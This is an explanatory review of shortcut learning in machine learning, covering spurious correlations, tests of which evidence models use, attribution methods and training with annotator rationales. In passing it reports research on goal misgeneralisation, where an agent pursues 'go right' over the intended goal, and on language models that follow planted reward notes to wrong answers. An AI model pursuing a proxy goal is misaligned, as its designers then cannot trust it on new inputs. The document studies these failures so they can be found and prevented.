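# Training models to rely on the correct evidence rather than just produce correct outputs

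## How a model can be right on the wrong evidence

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples that pair an input with its correct answer, called the label. Training adjusts the model to bring its answers closer to the labels, regardless of what in the input produced those answers. A model can therefore learn to answer correctly by relying on something that merely accompanied the right answer in its training data, and it then fails when that association changes. Some training methods try to prevent this by supervising the evidence a model uses as well as its answers. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) states the aim that the rules a model learns should carry over to new conditions and agree with what experts know about the problem.

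*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard example, image classifiers that recognise cows on pasture but fail on cows photographed at a beach. The cow's shape is the *intended evidence*, meaning the features that ought to decide the answer. Grass is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but ought not to decide it, and whose link to the answer can change. A model's *reliance* on a feature is how much its output changes when someone changes that feature and holds the rest fixed. For example, if someone pastes the same cow onto sand, the drop in the "cow" score measures the model's reliance on the background.

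*Ordinary training*, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error on the pooled training data. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) test* uses data in which features relate to answers differently than they did in training. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, photographs of cows on beaches are an OOD test. A random tenth of the original photographs, held back before training, would not be one because grass predicts cows equally well in that set.

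The "ought" in these definitions is a human judgement. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the moon. Machine learning uses the word more loosely, so a correlation can be spurious in one sense but not the other. Ross and colleagues describe a model for setting priorities among pneumonia patients that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk. The pattern in the records was real, because asthmatic patients had received better care, but using it to decide who needs care would have been dangerous. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) therefore let the analyst decide which dependences are unwanted in each application.

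### How a shortcut becomes linked to the label

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) separates three mechanisms, including one in which the label itself produces the shortcut. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, which then shows up on the X-ray. In the data used in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), most images labelled pneumothorax contained a drain. The classifier did far worse on images without one, which come from the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

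*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that a classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, was 0.85 for images with chest drains and 0.77 for images without. Reliance on drains may not explain all of this difference, since a large lung collapse is both easier to see and more likely to be treated with a drain.

The label and the shortcut can also have a common cause. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that worked at the hospitals that supplied its training scans but did poorly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. The token and the rate of pneumonia both depended on the hospital, and neither affected the other.

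Finally, the way data is collected can create a correlation that doesn't exist outside the data. Veitch and colleagues imagine a set of reviews restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, "horror" will predict a high rating in this data set but not among films in general.

Grunenwald and colleagues planted all three kinds of shortcut in three text-classification data sets. For the kind that the label produces, they inserted the word "moon" or "sun" into Amazon book reviews so that the word agreed with the label (helpful or unhelpful) in 70% of one half of the training data and 90% of the other. They also corrupted a fifth of the training labels, which made the text itself less predictive of the label. A model trained in the ordinary way reached 81.4% accuracy on held-out data of the same kind. When they reversed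 the link between word and label, accuracy fell to 11.7%, far below chance. Reversal lowered accuracy in all nine combinations of data set and kind of shortcut, but the size of the drop varied widely, and a news classifier with a selection shortcut still scored 75.6%.

Prediction tasks differ in causal direction, a distinction that goes back to *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012). In some tasks the input causes the label, as when readers vote a product review helpful because of what it contains. In others the label causes the input, as when a viewer's opinion of a film, recorded as a star rating, shapes the words of the review. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that classification tasks more often seem to be of the second kind, where the model infers a cause from its effects.

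The causal direction between input and label determines what can stay fixed when the data change. If the input causes the label, the rule from input to label can stay the same while the mix of inputs shifts. If the label causes the input, the inputs typical of each label can stay the same, but the best prediction also depends on how common each label is. For example, when a disease becomes rarer, a diagnosis requires stronger evidence even though the symptoms haven't changed. Veitch and colleagues point out that a training penalty against shortcuts has to match the causal direction, and that a mismatched penalty may discard useful evidence.

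### A worked example with two features

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use a small statistical model to describe the difficulty precisely. In its simplest case, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The intended feature x₁ equals y plus noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shortcut x₂ equals y plus independent noise from the same distribution.

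Ordinary training looks for weights w₁ and w₂ such that w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ comes as close as possible to y, in average squared error. The best weights solve two equations:

2w₁ + w₂ = 1
w₁ + 2w₂ = 1

The coefficient 2 is the average of each feature's square (1 from the label, 1 from the noise). The coefficient 1 is the average product of the two features, and the 1 on the right is the average product of each feature and the label. The solution is w₁ = w₂ = 1/3, so the model outputs the sign of x₁ + x₂.

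To find the model's accuracy, suppose y = +1; the other case is symmetric. The model is right whenever the sum x₁ + x₂ is positive. This sum has mean 2 and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The accuracy is therefore Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.414) = 92.1%, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

If the shortcut x₂ becomes pure noise while the weights stay the same, the sum has mean 1 and accuracy is Φ(1/√2) = Φ(0.707) = 76.0%. If x₂ reverses to −y plus noise, the sum has mean 0 and accuracy is Φ(0) = 50%. The output of a model that uses only x₁ has mean 1 and standard deviation 1 in every case, so its accuracy stays at Φ(1) = 84.1%.

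| Model | Training distribution | Shortcut becomes noise | Shortcut reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features, equal weights | 92.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Intended feature only | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Shortcut only | 84.1% | 50.0% | 15.9% |

The desired model is eight points less accurate on the training distribution, so anyone who trains several models and keeps the one with the best held-out accuracy will discard it. Accuracy on that distribution also doesn't distinguish the desired model from one that uses only the shortcut.

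*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a shortcut and its error on data like the training data. Grunenwald and colleagues compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation, a method that discourages models from using features whose link to the label varies between data sources. In their nine text experiments, ordinary training did better by 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data, but worse on all nine tests in which the shortcut's link to the label was reversed.

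Sometimes the intended evidence is enough to determine the answer, so a model that uses a shortcut scores the same as one that doesn't. Jia and Wu (2026) created this situation in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*. They fine-tuned language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which the note "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others. Every training label was correct, and a model could match all of them either by solving the questions or by following the notes.

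When Jia and Wu then moved the high-reward note to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97–100% of common-sense questions, compared with 12–16% for models trained without notes. A nonsense word, "Florp", worked as well in place of "Reward". The models trained with notes still averaged 72–78% accuracy when tested without them, so that test alone would not have revealed their dependence on the notes.

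Published benchmarks can also hide a model's reliance on the wrong evidence. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average. A text-only model with 3 billion parameters, trained on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, beat every frontier model on the held-out test and beat radiologists by more than ten points on average. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that a model used the images. These results don't prove that a model ignores an image when it has one, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say of their own similar findings in *MedQA-MM*.

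### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Swapping the names of x₁ and x₂ in the worked example leaves the distribution of training examples unchanged, so no procedure that uses only the features and labels can determine which feature is intended. A larger sample only brings the estimated weights closer to 1/3 each.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study a more general version of the model in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. Even with infinitely many samples, the most accurate classifier for the training distribution still uses the unstable features. They add that the causal arrow between the label and the intended features could point either way without changing the data.

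Features in real data are rarely interchangeable, and every learning procedure prefers some over others when several predict the right answer. These preferences favour whatever is easy to learn, which may be the wrong evidence. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, where shape, size and position all gave the answer. The network relied on position, although people would use shape. The researchers also found that shortcuts persist in very large data sets.

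*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) deliberately trains several models that perform alike on familiar data but differently on out-of-distribution (OOD) tests. It concludes that validation on familiar data is unreliable for choosing among them without further assumptions, and that even a good OOD score may be accidental. Such cases call for additional information about the task.

Different training data can provide that information. When Jia and Wu made the note mark the correct option only half the time in training, one of their models followed a misleading note on 5.3% of science questions, compared with 94.6% after training with a perfectly reliable note. A few exceptions may have much less effect. If 2% of the training examples in the two-feature model carry a reversed shortcut, the weights barely change, to about 0.35 on the intended feature and 0.31 on the shortcut. The shortcut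 still helps on the other 98%, and ordinary training averages over all the examples.

### What a person can supply

The missing information has to come from someone who knows which features are the correct evidence, or who can arrange the data to distinguish those features from the others. This information takes several forms, and each relies on its own assumption.

- An annotator can mark the passages or image regions that justify the answer, or, as in the method of Ross and colleagues, those that should not matter. This assumes that the evidence occupies a separable part of the input. One can mask a patch of grass, but hardly a writer's tone. If training then penalises the model's explanations for pointing elsewhere, it also assumes that those explanations describe the model's behaviour faithfully.
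- An editor can change the intended feature so that the correct answer changes, or change the shortcut so that it does not. The edit must alter only what the editor meant to alter. Edits that change the answer must also, between them, cover every intended feature, because Joshi and He show that an unedited one looks just like a shortcut.
- Environment labels record which portion of the data, such as one hospital or one website, each example came from. Nobody has to name the shortcut. Its link to the label must differ between environments, however, while that of the intended evidence stays the same.
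- Group labels record the value of the shortcut on each example, so that training can give weight to the rare combinations, such as cows on sand. Someone must already have identified the shortcut and be able to measure it.
- Written reasons explain in words why an answer is right, and can describe evidence that has no particular location in the input. They help only if a model trained to produce good reasons also bases its answers on them. Asadi and colleagues give grounds for doubt: the models in their tests described, in confident detail, images that nobody had supplied.

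### Outputs, reasons and goals

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. In much alignment training, people, or a *reward model* trained on their preferences, score a system's answers, and training adjusts the system to raise its scores. Two systems that give the same outputs on every training input get the same scores, even if they use different evidence. They can still give different outputs on inputs that training did not cover.

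*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collects failures from released language models. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Contradicting a user is often right, but here something about the form of the question appears to have triggered it. The examples came from an automated search for failures, so they do not show how often ordinary users encounter one.

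The problem has an older form in reinforcement learning, in which a system (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the reward was correct on every level but fitted "go right" as well as "get the coin". When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They called this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

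Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. The same share of exceptions hardly changed the weights in the two-feature example, probably because a coin is better evidence than x₁. An agent that heads for the coin can earn the reward on every level, whereas one that just goes right can miss it on the exceptions and does no better on the other levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere.

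Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalized the argument as theorems in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. A level gives no training signal against the wrong goal if the best way to pursue that goal is also the best way to pursue the right one. If levels where the two goals require different behavior are rare enough, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere still counts as nearly optimal on average.

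Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, so the agent trains more on the rare levels. In theory, this rules out goal misgeneralisation up to a small tolerance. In their grid-world experiments, current versions of the method reduced it without always removing it. The proof assumes that the designers can train on levels that separate the two goals and that the reward is reliable there. If every level available before deployment fits both goals, the adversary cannot find one that separates them.

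## Measuring which evidence a trained model uses

Before anyone can measure a model's reliance on a feature, someone must decide which features to change. A full measurement has four steps:

1. List features that might be shortcuts.
2. Test which of them predict the label in the training data.
3. Edit each remaining feature out of real inputs, without changing the correct answer, and check whether the model's output changes.
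4. Measure the size of the change.

A correlation found in step 2 shows only that using the feature could help a model predict the label. The model may have learned a better feature instead, or the feature may be too rare to have affected training. *Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023) compares how much changing a feature changes the correct label with how much it changes the model's prediction. Ideally the two effects match. Changing a pure shortcut doesn't change the correct label, so it shouldn't change the prediction either.

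### How UNMASK works

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated all four steps for text classifiers in *UNMASK*. Their main task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). They trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI, a crowdsourced collection of such sentence pairs.

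GPT-4o proposed candidate surface patterns from batches of training examples with the labels withheld. It wrote each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any input. One rule checks whether the hypothesis contains a negation such as "no" or "never". A second model, Qwen3-32B, checked the rules against the examples, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. After these repairs and the removal of duplicates, 172 of the 625 candidates remained.

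Ravuru and Srivastava then counted how often each rule was true for each label. They used Fisher's exact test to calculate the probability of seeing an association at least as strong if the rule and the label were unrelated. With 172 rules and three labels, some associations would look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests and repeated the significant tests on a held-out 30% of the examples. They also required an odds ratio of at least 1.5. The ratio for negation was 2.86, meaning that the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high when the hypothesis contained a negation. They kept the ten rules that scored best on strength, coverage and precision.

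The next step is to screen the trained model on examples where the cue and label conflict, such as pairs that have a negation in the hypothesis but are not contradictions. A model that relies on negation should answer "contradiction" more often on these pairs than on pairs without one. All ten rules passed this screen on both models. The screen is easy to run because it needs no new text, but the conflicting examples may share some other property that causes the model's errors.

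To address that problem, GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the cue while keeping the correct label. In one pair, the premise stated that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may both take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis contradicted this using "neither" and "no one knows". The edited hypothesis used "cannot" and "unknown" instead, which the rules do not cover. The Python rule checked that the cue was gone, and Qwen3-32B labelled the new pair without seeing the old label. Rejected edits went back to GPT-4o with feedback.

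Ravuru and Srivastava compared the probability the model gave to the label associated with a cue before and after each edit. They counted the cue as used if removing it lowered this probability by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was significant at the 1% level in a paired t-test.

### Which shortcuts the models used

The edits confirmed nine of the ten cues on BERT and six on RoBERTa. For each model, they confirmed the same cues in all three training runs. The table lists five of the cues with their average shift on BERT.

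| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Shift on BERT (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
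| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

Both models had trained on the same data, yet BERT used three contradiction cues for which RoBERTa showed no significant effect. A list of correlations would not have shown this difference. The cue with the highest odds ratio failed the test on both models, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model uses it. That conclusion is too strong, because only 27 usable pairs remained for this cue and BERT's average shift was almost as large as its shift for negation. By their own estimate, the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

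The edits confirmed no cues on two collections of film reviews. The rules were lists of words such as "terrible" and "superb", which easily passed the statistical tests. Thirteen rules had enough examples to test, and removing the words changed the average probability by less than one point. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because sentiment words are the intended evidence. However, the result does not show that BERT ignores those words. An edit that removes "terrible" from a negative review must leave other negative wording in place to keep the label correct, and BERT can rely on that wording. Edits that preserve the answer are therefore a poor measure of reliance on intended evidence.

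The third task, CivilComments, is to recognise toxic online comments. All ten cues passed, and removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 points. These figures overstate each cue's effect because the edits removed several cues at once when they occurred together. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed one cue at a time, nine still passed on BERT.

Insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect. An insult is reasonable evidence of toxicity, but BERT often fails to recognise comments that are still toxic after the insult is removed. The procedure can show that a model uses a feature, but a person still has to decide whether the model should use it.

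Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two steps on RewardBench2, a set of preferred and rejected answers for evaluating reward models. In its safety section, a refusal phrase in reply to a request for personal information predicted the preferred answer with an odds ratio of 161. They had no reward model to test in this experiment, so the result describes only the data. Refusing such a request may also be right.

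### A flip-rate calculation

A simpler measure of reliance is the *flip rate*, the share of edits that change the model's answer. In a hypothetical example, an editor replaces "horror" with "romance" in 200 film reviews and tries to keep each reviewer's opinion the same. A classifier that predicts whether the rating was high or low changes its answer on 30 of them, a flip rate of 15%.

An audit then finds that 12 of the edits (6%) changed the opinion too. "Frightening" is praise for a horror film but not for a romance. On these 12 reviews the classifier ought to change its answer, and it does so on 9. The other 21 flips come from the 188 sound edits, so the corrected flip rate is 21/188 = 11.2%. In general, if f is the observed flip rate, e the share of faulty edits and c the flip rate on those, the corrected rate is

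(f − e × c) / (1 − e) = (0.15 − 0.06 × 0.75) / 0.94 = 0.112.

A classifier that did not use genre but reacted to the faulty edits in the same way would still have a flip rate of 9/200 = 4.5%. The flip rate also does not count changes that stay on the same side of the decision threshold. If the classifier's confidence in a high rating falls from 95% to 60%, its answer stays the same, but the paired probability shift is 35 points.

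The same error can affect UNMASK. A human reviewer audited 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label, 49 of 50 on CivilComments and 45 of 50 on language inference. The five language inference failures were borderline cases, such as "never" softened to "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into a neutral pair. If a model that ignores the cue lowered its probability of "contradiction" by 50 points on a tenth of the pairs, the average shift would be 5 points, which exceeds the 3-point threshold.

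RoBERTa received the same edited pairs as BERT, but its probabilities hardly changed for the cue that combines "there" or "is" with "no" or "none". Faulty edits are therefore unlikely to explain BERT's shift on that cue.

### Using the confirmed cues to retrain the models

Ravuru and Srivastava reused the rules to sort training examples into groups by cue and label, then used these groups as input to several existing methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts. They tested the language-inference models on HANS, a set of pairs in which the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis but often does not entail it. For example, "The clerk thanked the judge" does not entail "The judge thanked the clerk".

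One method trains a classifier together with a simple model that sees only the cues, so that the classifier focuses on what the cues cannot explain. It also reweights the examples. This raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. On pairs with overlapping words and no entailment, BERT's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 55.5%, though results differed widely between training runs. On two related kinds of non-entailment it reached only 19% and 35%, because BERT still predicted entailment from shared words in most of those cases.

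Reducing a model's measured reliance on a list of cues does not guarantee a matching gain on new data. The methods that reduced it most did not do best on HANS. Retraining the whole of BERT on balanced groups shrank the probability shifts by 62% on average and brought HANS accuracy to 56.8%. The cue-only method without reweighting shrank them by 52%, with large variation between runs, and reached 63.8%.

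For CivilComments the measure was *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut value where the model does worst. Each group paired a label, toxic or non-toxic, with one of eight demographic identities that a comment might mention. Ordinary training gave BERT 92.6% accuracy on average but 59.0% on its worst group. Retraining only the last layer on groups formed by the rules raised BERT's worst-group accuracy to 71.8% and RoBERTa's from 55.7% to 72.1%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reported 70.1% for the same kind of retraining with hand-labelled groups. The rules thus replaced the manual labels without lowering worst-group accuracy, although they covered only six of the eight identities.

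It is less clear that the editing step contributed to this gain. Dropping the one cue that failed the one-at-a-time test raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 71.8%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

### Worst-group accuracy and contrast sets

Worst-group accuracy requires no edits, but it covers only known shortcuts. A group may also score badly because its examples are hard, rather than because the model relies on a shortcut. The worst group can also be small. In the version that Ravuru and Srivastava used for MNLI, it had 87 examples, so one answer changed the score by more than a percentage point.

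Worst-group accuracy can also hide a trade-off between groups. With one retraining method on CivilComments, it was 69.3% using groups based on a plain list of insults and 66.0% using UNMASK's groups. UNMASK's version was more accurate than the average of the simpler alternatives on all eight non-toxic groups and less accurate on all eight toxic ones. Averaged over the sixteen groups, the methods differed by less than 0.6 points.

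A *contrast set* tests whether a model responds to the intended evidence. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small changes to test inputs. These changes usually altered the correct answer but left most of the wording, including any shortcuts, in place. The paper's strictest measure, consistency, is the share of sets in which a model answers the original and every edited version correctly.

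"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" (2020) built contrast sets, groups of test examples with small edits that usually change the correct answer, for ten language data sets. It tested a model at or near the state of the art at the time on each. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions, and it got every example right in 77.8% of the sets. People scored 94.3% on the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones, so the edits had not made the task noticeably harder. On Quoref, a reading-comprehension test, people's scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so part of the model's drop probably reflects harder questions.

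The most severe failure came from a program that analyses sentence structure and had scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark. In "they demanded talks with great urgency", the phrase starting with "with" describes the demanding, but in "they demanded talks with local US commanders" it describes the talks. The program was consistent on only 17.3% of sets of sentences like these, and almost never changed its analysis when the words after "with" changed.

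Gardner and colleagues note that a contrast set can reveal a fault but cannot show that a model is sound, because the experts make only a few of the possible edits. A failure also does not identify the shortcut that caused it, though recording what each edit changed helps narrow down the possibilities. On DROP, a test of reasoning over paragraphs, the model scored 47.3 on edits that reordered events and 67.5 on edits that added a reasoning step. Making the edits takes moderate effort, at one to three minutes each for most of the data sets.

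### Deleting the evidence

A *rationale* is the part of an input that justifies the answer, according to an annotator or to a method that explains the model. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, test whether a model depends on a rationale by deleting text. If m(x) is the model's probability for its predicted answer on the full input x, and r is the rationale, then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
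sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

Suppose a model gives an answer 90% probability on the full text, 35% without the rationale and 80% on the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.55 and sufficiency 0.10. A rationale that captures the evidence the model uses should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

DeYoung and colleagues used these measures to compare ways of extracting rationales from the same model. On film reviews, the words with the highest attention weights (explained below) agreed best with the words that people had marked. But deleting the words chosen by LIME, a method that perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the results, lowered the model's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random words. A rationale can therefore seem sensible to people but miss much of what the model uses.

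Deleting text leaves fragments unlike anything in the training data, and the model may react to the broken grammar. If the text contains the same evidence twice, deleting one copy may have no effect even though the model uses both. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) computed sufficiency for human-annotated rationales in six data sets. They conclude that sufficiency mainly measures how much the surrounding text affects the prediction, and a good score did not predict that training on the rationales would help.

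### How attribution methods work

An *attribution method* scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. It doesn't require editing the input or listing suspected shortcuts in advance, so it might reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought of.

An *input gradient* is the rate at which the output changes when one input feature changes slightly. A common variant, *input-times-gradient*, multiplies this rate by the feature's value. The two can disagree even on the two-feature model of the previous section, whose output is (x₁ + x₂)/3. Both gradients are 1/3 on every input, so the features appear equally important. But if x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0.3, input-times-gradient gives 1.0 and 0.1, so the intended feature appears ten times as important. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a change in each feature, while the product measures how much each feature added to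 this output.

Other methods use *attention weights*. Transformers such as BERT process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, every position takes in information from other positions, and the attention weights set the proportions. The simplest attribution method uses the weights in the top layer, but by then each position already contains information from several tokens.

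*Attention rollout*, from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), follows the weights through all the layers. A common form averages each layer's parallel sets of weights into one matrix A. It then mixes in the identity matrix I, because each position also carries its own content forward, and multiplies the layers together:

Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I
R = Â(top layer) × … × Â(first layer)

For example, a two-layer model might process a text with two tokens, P and Q, and read its answer from P's position. In the first layer, both positions attend only to P, and in the second, P attends only to Q. Top-layer attention gives Q all the credit. Rollout gives P 0.75 and Q 0.25, because half of what Q's position held after the first layer came from P.

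Rollout is still an approximation. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) cautions that it describes how attention spreads information rather than the exact computation inside the model. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout's scores also do not depend on which answer the user wants to explain. They therefore cannot separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it.

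*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) measured how well word-importance scores from several attribution methods agreed with human rationales for the same sentiment classifier, on a scale where random scores get 50. Agreement was 35.6 for top-layer attention and 50.7 for input-times-gradient. For two multi-layer methods, rollout and ALTI, it was 27.9 and 59.0. Whether the classifier appeared to use sensible words therefore depended on the method. The paper also found that training can improve agreement without a corresponding change in the model's reliance on the rationale words.

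According to research reviewed in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025), gradient attributions can be unstable and can be manipulated without changing the model's predictions. Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work.

### Attributions as detectors of unknown shortcuts

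Researchers test attribution methods by planting a shortcut in the training data and checking whether the attribution scores reveal it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, used words as the shortcuts in text classification. Some of the most popular configurations of these methods performed poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked well on BERT.

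*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested image classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. The researchers linked one class to a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes and counted how many moved to the linked class. They counted a model as relying on the cue if at least 85% of the images moved, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

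On hand X-rays with the tag, four gradient-based methods highlighted it. Their maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. But maps for normal models, which did not use the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model relies on it. The researchers had trouble detecting the blur with these methods even when they knew to look for it. A user who does not suspect the cue may have only images without it, and on those images the maps gave no conclusive warning.

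Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). People who had not been warned about possible shortcuts gave a model that relied on one a median rating of 3 with any of three kinds of explanation and 4 without an explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, but none of these groups clearly rejected the model. Among people who had been warned, only those using a method that tests for a named concept rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

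*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) counters in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a common score for comparing methods on that task. Newer methods have had more success with planted shortcuts. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained image classifiers with a shortcut at four rates. The scores that its attribution method gave to real image concepts fell along with the classifiers' accuracy on clean images, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two data sets. This shows that the scores can track reliance across a series of models, which is easier than judging a single model with an unknown fault.

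*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) measures how much classifiers that use both an image and a text depend on each one for a given prediction. The method flags inputs where this balance is unusual compared with a reference set. In tests, it caught every planted image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, without false alarms. A looser threshold caught 81.0% of the text shortcuts, with false alarms on 4.4% and 6.7% of clean inputs in the two data sets. The method would presumably miss a shortcut that was common in the reference set, because the balance would look normal.

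People cannot see some shortcuts even when an attribution map points to the right place. For example, models can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray using features that a human viewer cannot see. To detect such shortcuts, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers, 2025) compares models across a whole data set instead of inspecting single images. It ranks image regions by their importance to the model under test, a model trained on balanced data and a model trained to predict the sensitive attribute. The comparison works without a visible cue, but it needs labels for the attribute, so someone must already suspect that the model relies on it.

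## Teaching with passages that annotators marked

Annotators who label a text usually know which passages decided the label, but ordinary training uses only the label. In several methods, annotators also mark these passages, called rationales, which then serve as extra training data or as an extra prediction target. Most of the researchers who developed these methods wanted higher accuracy from fewer labelled examples. Only some of the experiments tested whether rationales also stop a model from using shortcuts.

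### Deleting the marked passages

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) introduced an early version of this approach in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, using 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. One of the researchers read 1,800 of the reviews and highlighted phrases that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film, about 8.6 per review. The other 200 reviews were the test set.

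For each highlighted phrase, they made a *contrast example*, a copy of the review without that phrase. A good classifier should be less confident about the copy than about the original. Their classifier was a linear support vector machine, which gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. A positive total means a positive review. If x is the review, v the copy, w the weights and y the label (+1 or −1), training imposes two constraints:

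y (w·x) ≥ 1
y (w·x − w·v) ≥ μ

The usual constraint above requires the score to be on the correct side of zero by some margin. The added constraint requires that deleting the phrase lower the score for the correct label by at least μ. Training may violate either constraint but incurs a penalty for doing so, and the researchers tuned μ and the penalties on held-out data.

In a linear model, w·x − w·v is, up to a scaling factor, the total weight of the words that disappear with the phrase. The new constraint therefore strengthens the weights of marked words but does not limit the weights of other words. In the earlier two-feature example, it would tend to raise the weight on x₁ without capping the weight on x₂, so it does little to prevent the model from relying on a shortcut.

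With 1,600 training reviews, the contrast examples raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Training on the highlighted phrases alone did worse than ordinary training, and worse even than training on the reviews with those phrases removed, so the annotator had not marked all the useful evidence. The test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the gain does not show whether the model relied less on shortcuts.

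In a timing study, highlighting roughly doubled the annotation time for three of four annotators and multiplied it by 4.5 for the other. Much of the benefit came from annotating only half the reviews:

| Training reviews | No rationales | Rationales on half | Rationales on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.2% |

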